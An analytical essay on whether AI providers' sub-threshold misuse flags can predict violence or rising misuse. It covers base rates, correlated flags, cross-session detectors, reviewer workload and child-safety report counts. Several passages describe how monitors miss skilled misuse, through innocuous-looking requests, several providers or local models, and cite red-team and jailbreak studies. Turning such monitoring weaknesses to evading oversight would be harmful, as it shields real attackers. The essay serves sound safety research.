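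Mother Jones put ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million in April 2026, so 200 referrals would be roughly one for every 4 million users. That figure shows how rare referrals are but not how selective the reviewers were. The number of accounts that people reviewed for possible violence would be a more useful denominator. Tracking the reviewed accounts that weren't referred would mean following 50 accounts if OpenAI referred 200 of 250, but 199,800 if it referred 200 of 200,000.

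### What exposed seven scams and influence operations

Scammers and propagandists often use a chatbot every day for months, so they have many more chances to set off flags than a lone attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers seven operations whose accounts the company banned. The table lists what OpenAI discloses about how each one was discovered.

| Operation | What the users did | What first exposed it | Earlier flag or refusal |
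|---|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | Ran a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| False Witness | Posed as lawyers to defraud people who had already lost money to scams | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Silver Lining Playbook | Drafted emails to American officials and analysts, possibly to recruit them | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Trolling Stone | Wrote comments supporting an alleged cult leader | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
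| No Bell | Wrote articles on African politics that favoured Russia | A lead from Meta | Not disclosed |
| Fish Food | Wrote posts for a Russian network | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Cyber special operations | Planned and documented campaigns against critics of the Chinese government | Not disclosed | A refusal before the ban |

One operation had a known warning before it was banned, and it's unclear whether the other six did. OpenAI may have good reasons for not saying more, since explaining how it detected one operation could help the next one hide.

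In the Chinese case, an openly malicious request came before a fairly dull editing task, reversing the expected order from weak to strong warnings. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused and the user stopped. At the end of the month, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. The account was still open after the refusal, so the first request fell below the threshold for a ban, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the refusal prompted anyone to look at the account.

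The wider misuse began before the refusal. The user's other reports described older operations, and OpenAI found online traces of one from 2023, in which someone spread a fake obituary of a living dissident. The Takaichi campaign seems to have achieved little. The most popular meme OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, so the campaign probably wouldn't count as a serious incident. Date Bait may have been worse, since OpenAI thinks it was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month.

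Skilled users may leave very little for a classifier to find. Some of the Silver Lining Playbook requests looked like ordinary recruitment emails or requests for help installing software, and were suspicious mainly when combined with a fake company and an interest in government staff. People can also divide their work between several providers, as the No Bell user did by also using Google's Gemini. The Chinese operation ran AI models on its own computers, where no provider could record a flag. A provider that uses its past flags to learn how to recognize dangerous users will therefore learn mostly about careless ones.

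Flags can also be missing for reasons unrelated to a user's skill. According to Mother Jones, more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans, whose terms largely keep their conversations from OpenAI. One threat assessment leader said most of the half-dozen chatbot cases he had seen involved a risk of workplace violence. If a provider doesn't scan an account, the absence of flags is not evidence that its user is harmless.

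### Cases chosen by their outcome

Of five well-known attacks, there is public evidence of a flag beforehand for only one, Tumbler Ridge. Most of the information in this table comes from Mother Jones.

| Attack | How the attacker or suspect used ChatGPT | Flag before the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, January 2025 | Asked about explosives and avoiding surveillance | Unknown, though OpenAI says ChatGPT gave warnings |
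| Shooting at Florida State University, April 2025 | Asked about past attackers, busy times on campus and a shotgun | Unknown; OpenAI identified the account afterwards |
| Stabbings at a Finnish school, May 2025 | Made hundreds of queries over nearly four months | Unknown |
| Tumbler Ridge shootings, February 2026 | Described gun violence over several days | Yes, in June 2025 |
| Killings of two University of South Florida students, 2026 | Asked about disposing of a body | Unknown |

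OpenAI could provide some of the missing information, but has little reason to volunteer it while the British Columbia government and survivors of Tumbler Ridge are suing the company.

Even if all five attackers had earlier flags, that would be evidence about P(earlier flag | attack), the share of attackers whom the provider had flagged. A reviewer looking at a flagged account needs P(attack | flag), the share of flagged accounts that lead to an attack. The two can differ greatly. For example, most people with pneumonia have a cough, but a cough usually has some other cause. The five cases don't show whether 20 accounts were flagged in total or 20 million, because people who were flagged and did nothing don't appear in the news.

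The Florida State shooting makes the suspect's earlier ChatGPT questions look like warning signs. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that in 2024 he asked whether the Oklahoma City bombing was justified and, a couple of months later, how the American Revolution differed from modern terrorism. He also asked about terrorist plots in a Call of Duty game. In March 2025, a month before the shooting, he asked whether the Columbine and Virginia Tech attackers were considered terrorists. A history student who plays video games could easily have asked all of these questions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and didn't encourage anything harmful.

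His questions about when the student union was busiest and what happens to school shooters in court are harder to explain innocently together. But people found that combination by searching the records of someone they already suspected, as prosecutors did in the South Florida case. According to ABA Journal's *Suspect in students' killings asked ChatGPT how to dispose of bodies*, the suspect asked what would happen to a body in a garbage bag in a dumpster days before the students went missing. Crime writers probably ask similar questions often. Unless a system recorded a flag when he asked, the question may be useful at trial, but it doesn't show that the classifier can give a warning.

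Choosing cases by outcome can also exaggerate the share of attackers who had earlier flags, because an attacker who asked a chatbot many alarming questions is more likely to become a well-known AI case than one who used it only for homework. Successful referrals to police could make the share look too low, if the people police stop never appear on a list of attackers. Neither bias gets smaller as journalists collect more cases of the same kind.

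A provider can still use known attacks to choose which flags to study, and Tumbler Ridge suggests studying cases in which reviewers found a serious breach and argued about calling the police. To learn how often such cases end in violence, OpenAI would have to follow every one of them forward from the flag. For June 2025, that means finding out what became of every user it banned over violence without telling the police, only one of whom the public knows about.

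## How well can sub-threshold flags pick out a dangerous account?

A flag can make an account 60 times more suspicious than average and still leave it almost certainly harmless, because dangerous accounts are so rare. The positive predictive value depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless accounts that the system flags:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

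The numerator is the share of all accounts that are both dangerous and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, dangerous or not.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider has 10 million accounts, and 20 of them will cause a serious incident within a year. A sub-threshold flag appears on 60% of those 20 and 1% of the rest. The provider then has about 100,000 flagged accounts, of which 12, or about 1 in 8,300, are dangerous. The other eight dangerous accounts have no flag.

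Even if a flag caught all 20 dangerous accounts, only 1 in 5,000 flagged accounts would be dangerous. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would help more, raising the share to about 1 in 830. A provider could probably estimate its false-positive rate fairly well, since nearly every account is harmless, but to measure sensitivity it would have to find the dangerous accounts its flags missed.

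### Three flags on one account

Bayes' rule shows how several flags add up. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the flag appears on dangerous accounts than on harmless ones. Here it is 0.60 / 0.01, or 60. The odds that an account is dangerous start at about 1 to 500,000, and one flag multiplies them by 60, which again gives about 1 in 8,300.

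Suppose the provider checks every account three times, and some accounts are flagged each time. If the flags are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000. The odds that such an account is dangerous become 216,000 to 500,000, a probability of 30%. That would be a very good warning, though only about four of the 20 dangerous accounts would have all three flags (0.6³ = 22%).

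Independence here means that a harmless user who has been flagged once is no more likely than other harmless users to be flagged again, and likewise for dangerous users. But a crime novelist who triggers the flag in March while working on a book about poisoning will probably trigger it again in April and May. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million users, or one in 1,000, are like this novelist and trigger the flag at every check, while the remaining 90,000 false positives are random. A calculation that assumes independence would then greatly underestimate how many harmless users are flagged repeatedly.

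| Flags on the account | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 100,000 | 0.012% |
| Three, all independent | 4.3 | 10 | 30% |
| Three, with 10,000 "novelists" | 4.3 | 10,000 | 0.04% |
| Three, with "novelists" and equally persistent dangerous users | 12 | 10,000 | 0.12% |

Three flags are still better than one, but only by a factor of about 4 to 10 instead of 2,500. In the third row, the third flag makes an account slightly less suspicious. Nearly everyone with two flags is a novelist, and novelists always trigger the third check, while dangerous users trigger it only 60% of the time.

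In real data, different detectors tend to flag the same messages. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) ran two detectors, a word list and a moderation model, on 1.5 million messages that people had sent to chatbots. The word list flagged 2.12% of the messages, the moderation model flagged 3.65%, and at least one of them flagged 4.96%, so both must have flagged about 0.81%. That is about ten times the 0.08% expected if the two were unrelated. Very few of these people can have been planning a serious attack, so nearly all the double flags must come from users who were not.

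Of the flagged messages, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier flagged message. The word list flagged 6,403 attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), but these contained only 2,199 different texts, and one popular template accounted for 191 of them. The copies may have come from different people, so these figures don't show how often a single account repeats itself. The repetition suggests that a provider should remove duplicates before counting flags.

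*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) found similar clustering among risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot replies. A factor detected in one reply was more likely than usual to appear in the next, and different factors tended to appear together. The study treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of harm and repeated detections as useful for monitoring a conversation over time. That is reasonable as long as nobody combines the detections as if they were independent evidence.

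Running a classifier again on the same text doesn't produce new evidence either. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), most monitors score each message five times and average the results. Averaging reduces random variation in the score, but a monitor that misclassifies fiction as planning will probably do so all five times.

### Running totals, decay and summaries

A provider that uses more than one flag has to decide how to combine them. Averaging is a poor choice because one message that scores 0.9 and 99 that score 0.05 have an average of less than 0.06. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) argues for adding scores instead, and points to established methods in other fields, such as a Splunk security product in which each odd event adds to a risk score.

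It also wrongly describes Bayesian updating as a process in which evidence can only strengthen suspicion. If a user who asked about poisons then pastes in chapter 12 of a murder mystery, the likelihood ratio for that message is below 1 and the odds of danger should fall. A suspicion score that can only rise will eventually flag most heavy users.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, partly solves this by subtracting what a normal conversation would produce. *SafeDream* (2026) uses it to spot jailbreaks that develop over several messages. If r is a message's risk score, between 0 and 1, the total G after message t is:

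G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + log(r / (1 − r)) − κ)

The constant κ is the average value of log(r / (1 − r)) in harmless conversations. Ordinary messages roughly cancel out, so the total stays near zero, while a run of slightly suspicious messages raises it to the alarm level. *SafeDream* also has a grey zone below that level that triggers a closer check, much as Anthropic's cascade sends uncertain cases to a stronger classifier.

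Suppose a typical harmless message scores 0.05, which sets κ at −2.94, and the alarm level is 10. A novelist whose messages all score 0.10 adds about 0.75 to the running total with each message and sets off the alarm on the 14th, although none of the messages looked alarming. The method correctly detects that this user is unusual, but it can't distinguish someone writing a novel from someone planning an attack. Giving each user a personal κ would prevent this false alarm, but it would also miss someone who had been planning an attack since opening the account.

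Old flags should probably count for less than new ones. A simple way to do this is to multiply the running total by a fixed number each day before adding any new points. With a daily factor of 0.977, the total halves every 30 days, so ten points shrink to five after a month and to about 0.16 after six months. But eight months passed between OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge attacker and the shootings, and by then such a total would have lost more than 99% of its value. A longer half-life would preserve old warnings, but it would also keep the novelist under suspicion for years.

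Written summaries can preserve information that a number loses, such as that the user is writing a book. OpenAI has tested short safety summaries that give ChatGPT relevant context from earlier conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. In tests across several conversations, ChatGPT's rate of safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These figures measure the quality of the summaries and replies, not whether a summary helps predict who will attack someone. The lower factuality score matters more if a reviewer relies on the summary to judge a person.

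Summaries can also cover many users at once. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that summarizes conversations and groups similar ones. Researchers checked 1,094 of its groupings by hand and found that 97% of the broader groups had accurate titles. A group called "questions about poisons in fiction" could help a provider recognize a common, harmless reason for a flag, but the group could still include a dangerous user even if its title is accurate.

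### Detecting misuse across conversations

Accumulating evidence helps most when a user splits a harmful project into parts that look innocent separately. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this problem conversational risk accumulation. Several research groups have built detectors for it, and two report enough detail to estimate how well their detectors would perform when attackers are rare.

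*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained from the model and ignores what the user claims to want. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack, such as a fake login form for a phishing scam. A language model then reads the chatbot's replies in each session and marks which components they contain. The system keeps one list per user and raises a flag when the list covers a large enough part of any attack. Each component counts only once, however often it appears.

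Three detectors were tested on a balanced set of 336 harmful and harmless scenarios. One that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. Another, which picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, caught 72.0%, and the third, Magnet, caught 75.0%. About 95% of the detectors' flags were correct.

That 95% depends on half the scenarios being attacks. If the set contained 168 of each kind, the reported figures match six false alarms for Magnet and three for the session-by-session detector, or false-positive rates of 3.6% and 1.8%. At those rates, among the invented 10 million accounts, Magnet would catch 15 of the 20 dangerous ones and flag about 357,000 harmless ones, so only 1 in 24,000 flagged accounts would be dangerous. The session-by-session detector would catch nine, and 1 in 20,000 of the accounts it flagged would be dangerous. Magnet would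 therefore catch more of the dangerous accounts, but its flags would be no more likely to be correct.

Six false alarms are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could easily be 2% or 8%. Some of the scenarios that counted as harmless were failed attacks, so ordinary users might trigger fewer alarms. But the list for each user never gets shorter, so a web developer who builds login pages and email tools for several years could collect most of the components of a phishing attack.

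*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a system for finding hacking projects that an attacker has spread over many accounts. A standard monitor gives every request a suspicion score, and the system groups similar requests from different accounts. When the highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, and enough of the requests are individually suspicious, a language model reads them together. The researchers hid 50 attacks in traffic from ordinary coding and web-browsing tasks and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic.

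| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught about a fifth more attacks than the standard one without refusing more harmless conversations. But a stream with 272 harmful conversations would have 27,200 harmless ones, and the monitor would refuse 1.47% of those, or about 400, which is more than the number of harmful conversations. In the invented example, harmless accounts outnumber dangerous ones by 500,000 to 1, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

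The team also had six people attack the monitor for two months. Among other problems, this exposed that ambiguous examples stayed in the system's memory too long and caused many false alarms, as in the novelist example but on a larger scale. In response, the team removed duplicates and used only the most suspicious examples in each group. The attackers' later attempts were easier to catch, because people who try to get past a safeguard reuse variations of the same trick, even from new accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but extending a single conversation beyond the first few thousand words made little difference.

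Detectors that follow only one account can't track a user who switches to another. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that its own defence has this weakness, and suggests that providers could make throwaway accounts harder to open, for example with stronger identity or payment checks.

None of these tests measured how often the detectors flag people with an unusual but innocent interest. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) provides a way to do so. Its benchmark covers 26 types of attack and divides harmless traffic into easy cases and hard ones that resemble an attack, with a separate false-alarm rate for each. The rate on the hard cases matters more for sub-threshold flags, because harmless users who resemble attackers would make up most of a reviewer's queue.

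### Predicting violence in prisons and hospitals

Prison and hospital staff have long used structured checklists to judge who is likely to become violent. In a 2012 BMJ meta-analysis, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples of people assessed with such tools, totalling 24,827 people. About 24% of them offended over an average of roughly four years. A median of 41% of those whom the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk committed a violent offence, compared with 9% of those rated low risk. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't support using the tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

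The violence tools' positive predictive value of 41% is far higher than 1 in 8,300 almost entirely because of the high base rate. The tools caught 92% of the people who became violent but also flagged 64% of those who didn't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. On the invented 10 million accounts, a tool like that would catch 18 of the 20 dangerous users and flag 6.4 million others.

These checklists would have a higher likelihood ratio if staff counted only the highest scores. It is also harder to tell violent prisoners from other prisoners than to tell an attacker from someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes. A likelihood ratio of 60 for a chatbot flag is therefore conceivable, but generous, because the people who fill in the checklists often have criminal records, medical files and interviews to work from, while a classifier has only text.

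### How much can reviewers read?

If a person needs ten minutes to read a flagged account in context, 100,000 accounts take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for nine people, which is affordable. At the same rates, a service with 800 million users would have 8 million flagged accounts and need about 740 reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

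Difficult cases take much longer than ten minutes to review. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI also consults mental health and behavioural experts on cases that are hard to assess, and there can't be many such experts.

More reviewers wouldn't solve the problem that dangerous accounts are rare. Suppose reviewers were impressively accurate, recognizing 90% of the dangerous accounts they read and wrongly suspecting 1% of the harmless ones. They would pick out about 11 dangerous users and 1,000 harmless ones from the 100,000 flagged accounts, so roughly 1 in 94 of the users they picked would be dangerous. A full-time reviewer would see about one dangerous account a year and might never find out which one it was, so it would be hard to improve with so little feedback.

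### Ordering a queue and adding context

Flags can help reviewers decide which accounts to read first, even if nearly all of the flags are false alarms. If staff have time to review 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts flagged each year and choose at random, they will find an average of 0.12 dangerous ones a year, or about one every eight years. If ranking accounts by the severity and variety of their flags puts half of the 12 dangerous accounts in the top 1,000, staff will find six a year. When the ranking puts a harmless account too high, a reviewer spends a few minutes on it and the user loses some privacy.

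A flag can also add context to a stronger signal. Suppose a relative reports a threat, and reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the user will act on it. If they then find an earlier flag, and it still has a likelihood ratio of 60, the probability rises to 76%. The ratio will probably be much lower, though, because harmless people who make threats in anger also set off more flags than the average user. With a ratio of 5, the probability rises to 21%, which could still justify a closer look or change a decision. The earlier flag has to come from a different conversation, or reviewers will count the same words twice.

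The arithmetic doesn't support closing an account or calling the police because of a single sub-threshold flag. In the example, a provider that did this for every flag would act against more than 8,000 harmless people for every dangerous one, and would send the police 100,000 names a year. The provider could still ban someone whose messages clearly break its rules, because that decision depends on what the user did and doesn't require predicting what they will do.

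## Can the overall rate of sub-threshold flags warn of rising misuse?

The overall rate may reveal a large rise in a common kind of misuse, such as scams or hacking, if the provider can rule out other explanations. It is almost useless for detecting a rise in rare misuse, because nearly all the flags are false positives.

A service's flag rate is the number of flags in a period divided by exposure, for example flags per million exchanges in a week. If m is the share of exchanges that involve misuse, then:

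flag rate = m × sensitivity + (1 − m) × false-positive rate

Anthropic's first-stage probe escalates about 55,000 exchanges in every million. Suppose ten of the million are dangerous and the probe escalates all ten. If dangerous exchanges double, escalations rise by ten, or 0.02%. A rise in the false-positive rate from 5.500% to 5.501% would have the same effect, and many things can change that rate by much more.

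| What changes | Example | Likely effect on the flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier or threshold | The provider installs a new first stage | A jump on the day of the change |
| Products | A chatbot starts accepting images | A rise in one product |
| Users | Chemistry students return in September | A gradual or seasonal change |
| News | A poisoning trial makes headlines | A spike across many accounts, lasting days |
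| Testing | Researchers send 10,000 requests for weapon instructions | A spike from a few accounts |

### OpenAI's child-safety reports

OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse material show how much a count can change for reasons like these. American companies must report such material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. These cases have crossed the threshold for a report, so they aren't sub-threshold flags, but their count is just as hard to interpret.

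| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which doesn't give the number of users or uploaded images. Reports rose 79-fold in the first year and another 69% in the second. According to TechStory, OpenAI attributed the first rise to its greater capacity to review cases, new ways to upload images and the growth of its products. Each would raise the count even if the share of users who offend stayed the same.

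The number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold in that first year. The remaining factor of about 3.5 in the 79-fold increase comes from reports containing fewer pieces each. Growth and better detection could account for the 23-fold rise too. As a hypothetical example, four times as many users, three times as many uploads per user and twice the detection rate would produce a 24-fold rise without any increase in the share of users who offend.

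The counts also don't show how many people offended. OpenAI says it may report the same user or the same image more than once, and that follow-up reports add to the total. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company reports requests for abusive material as well as uploads. Someone who types a request that ChatGPT refuses and someone who uploads images of a real child can therefore each add one report. Offending may well have increased, but these figures can't show by how much.

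Amazon's reports misled people on a larger scale. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI that year, up from 67,000 in 2024. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had been scanning the data it uses to train AI models. None of Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 involved an AI-made image, but Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how newspapers and a Senate press release treated the figures for that period as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box for several different situations. Amazon had also used what its spokesperson called an "over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), and many of the matches were false positives.

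Changes in reporting rules can also affect a count. Reports of adults enticing children online rose by 158% in 2025, and NCMEC says a new law requiring companies to report such cases contributed to the rise.

OpenAI's figures could soon be even harder to compare. Its newest image classifier flags about half as many images while finding about as much abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will warn people who look for abusive material and pause their access for 24 hours. If flags fall in 2027, the cause could be the classifier, the warnings or a real drop in offending. OpenAI's planned figures on violence have a similar problem. Rijo reports that the first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, and that OpenAI planned to start introducing new limits on violent conversations partway through that period.

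### Keeping the measurement constant

A provider can correct for a change of classifier by running the new one on a fixed sample of old traffic. Suppose the old classifier flagged 5.0% of a million exchanges from January, and the new one flags 4.0% of the same exchanges, or 0.8 times as many. If the new classifier then flags 4.4% of live traffic in June, the old one would have flagged roughly 4.4 / 0.8 = 5.5%. The adjusted rate therefore rose by about a tenth, even though the raw rate fell from 5.0% to 4.4%.

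The factor of 0.8 is an average across categories. If the new classifier flags half as many chemistry questions but just as many hacking requests, the factor will be wrong once more people ask about hacking. The provider should therefore calculate a separate factor for each category. It should also run both classifiers on live traffic for a few weeks, because a sample from January won't include tricks that people invented later.

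Another remedy is to keep one classifier frozen and run it on a random sample of live traffic, only to measure the rate. Anthropic's probe would be a poor choice because it reads the internal numbers of a particular Claude model, which change when Anthropic replaces the model. A frozen classifier that reads only what users write avoids this problem. But users change how they write, and people who want to misuse a chatbot learn new ways to disguise their requests. After a year or two, a steady rate may only mean that the frozen classifier no longer recognizes much of the misuse. The provider would have to replace it occasionally and run the old and new classifiers together for a while.

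Neither remedy helps when the mix of products changes. Suppose a provider flags 6% of exchanges in its chatbot and 1% in its coding tool. In January the chatbot has 80% of the traffic, so the overall rate is 5%. By June each product has half the traffic, and hackers have discovered the coding tool, doubling its flag rate to 2%. The overall rate has still fallen to 4%, so the provider would see the problem only in separate figures for each product.

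Splitting the rate by user group helps in the same way. A rise confined to accounts less than a week old could mean that banned users are returning, or just that a marketing campaign brought in new users. Providers can also compare categories. If flags for hacking, self-harm and fraud all jump on the same day, the classifier is a more likely cause than three unrelated kinds of misuse increasing at once. To limit the effect of researchers' tests, a provider can exclude its own hired testers and count flagged accounts as well as flagged exchanges.

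### Setting an alarm limit

Once the measurement is reasonably constant, a control chart can show when the rate moves further than usual. Factory engineers have used these charts for about a century to notice when a machine starts making too many faulty parts. The provider calculates the mean and standard deviation of the weekly rate over a stable period, and investigates any week above this limit:

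alarm limit = mean + 3 × standard deviation

If the rates follow a normal distribution, chance alone will push about one week in 740 over the limit, or one every 14 years.

For independent events, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root. A service with a million exchanges a week and 55,000 escalations would have a standard deviation of about 235 and an alarm limit of about 55,700. Real traffic varies much more because of school terms, holidays and the news, so the alarm would go off often. The provider should instead set the limit from the variation it has observed. If the weekly count has a standard deviation of 2,000, the limit is 61,000. For dangerous exchanges alone to push the count that high, they would have to rise from ten per million to about 6,000, a 600-fold increase.

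A narrower count is much more sensitive. Suppose reviewers find 40 cases a month that are worrying enough to discuss calling the police. If the cases are independent, the limit is 40 + 3 × √40, or about 59, so a 50% increase would reach it.

Reviewers' standards can change too, as OpenAI's did when it made its referral criteria more flexible after Tumbler Ridge. A provider could mix some old cases into the queue each month, without identifying them to reviewers, and check whether the reviewers still make the same decisions.

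### Forecasting from the highest scores

Control charts detect changes in events that a provider already sees. Extreme-value forecasting tries to estimate how often something worse than anything yet observed will happen. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. The basic formula describes how quickly events become rarer above a high level u:

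P(X > x) = P(X > u) × [1 + ξ(x − u) / σ]^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the severity of an event, σ sets how quickly the probability falls, and ξ determines how likely very extreme events are. If ξ is above zero, they are relatively common. If ξ is below zero, severity has an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the probability shrinks by the same factor with each equal step in severity.

Road safety researchers apply this method to traffic conflicts, close encounters such as the near-crashes in the 100-car study. They can measure the seconds between two vehicles passing through the same spot, where a gap of zero means a crash. Suppose a camera at a junction records 200 gaps under 2 seconds in a month, 40 under 1.5 seconds and 8 under 1 second. The count falls by a factor of five with each half-second. If that continues, there will be 1.6 gaps a month under half a second and 0.32 crashes, or about one crash every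 three months. The engineer can make this forecast without waiting for crashes, but a small change in the factor changes it a lot. Starting from the same 200 gaps, a factor of four gives one crash every five or six weeks, and a factor of six gives one every six or seven months.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the method to chatbots. A model that refuses a dangerous request today may answer the same request once in 10,000 attempts, because its replies vary at random. They call this chance the elicitation probability, p. They converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test:

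log(1/n) = aψ + b

In this equation, ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds, and a and b are fitted constants. The line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose the best of 100 requests works once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases in n would shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the best of 100,000 requests should work about once in 60 attempts.

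The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated requests for each. In most tests, they measured the probability that Claude would write one particular harmful answer, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used all the scores instead of only the highest.

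*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers sampled replies from a model they had deliberately made less safe, then corrected for the change. Small probabilities matter because rare harmful answers can appear when a request is repeated many times. One version of Meta's Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took one reply to each, but to 74% when they took 10,000 replies to each. Innocent rewording of a request could change its probability of getting a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

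Jones and colleagues suggest using their method for live monitoring, to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. This could help a provider find weaknesses before users do. However, the method forecasts whether the model will help, not whether anyone will use that help to hurt people.

Forecasting attacks from classifier scores would be much harder, because the formula assumes that the observed events and the worse ones belong to one population. At the junction, most drivers are trying to avoid a crash, and those who crash are usually slightly less lucky or careful than those who narrowly avoid one. A driver who rams another car on purpose belongs to a different population, and nobody could predict how often that happens from the gaps between careful drivers.

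The highest classifier scores may come mostly from novelists and people testing limits. If so, a curve fitted to those scores would mostly predict how often these users will write something more extreme. An attacker who words requests carefully may get middling scores and not appear in the tail. The method of Jones and colleagues also depends on future requests resembling the tested ones, and they acknowledge that attackers may change their requests in response to the model.

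The provider also has no point to which it can extend the curve, because a classifier score of 1 isn't an attack in the way that a gap of zero seconds is a crash.

### Comparing flags with harm outside the service

To find out whether a rising flag rate means rising harm, a provider needs a count of harm that is independent of its flags. It could compare flags for fraud with losses that victims report to banks, and flags for hacking with data breaches. Arrests that follow the provider's own referrals would be a bad choice, since more flags could lead to more referrals and arrests.

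Official accounts of harm can lag by weeks or months, as a recent example from hacking shows. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software weaknesses that companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If hacking flags rose in August or September, they could have given a useful early warning, but checking this requires AI companies' monthly flag rates.

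*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, gives monthly counts of reports of personal data leaks caused by unauthorized access. There were 166 reports in April 2026, 163 in May, 185 in June, 212 in July, 235 in August, 303 in September, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Reports averaged about 52 a day in those 16 days, compared with 10 a day in September.

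A control chart would have raised an alarm before October, but the month of the alarm depends on the baseline. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 for the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month.

| Baseline | Standard deviation | Alarm limit | First month above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous fiscal year, mean 105 | Square root of the mean | 135 | April |
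| April–July 2026, mean 181.5 | Square root of the mean | 222 | August |
| April–July 2026, mean 181.5 | Observed variation | 249 | September |

An analyst who chose the baseline after October could make the warning look as early as they liked. Four months is also a very short baseline, especially when the count was already rising.

These figures are only a rough measure of AI misuse. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the Japanese news site Nippon.com, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but the regulator's table doesn't separate those from the rest. The table leaves out most financial and telecoms companies, and its numbers are preliminary. When hackers break into a contractor that handles data for other firms, the contractor and its clients may all report the same break-in. The regulator sorts reports by the month it received them, so some October reports may concern earlier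 break-ins.

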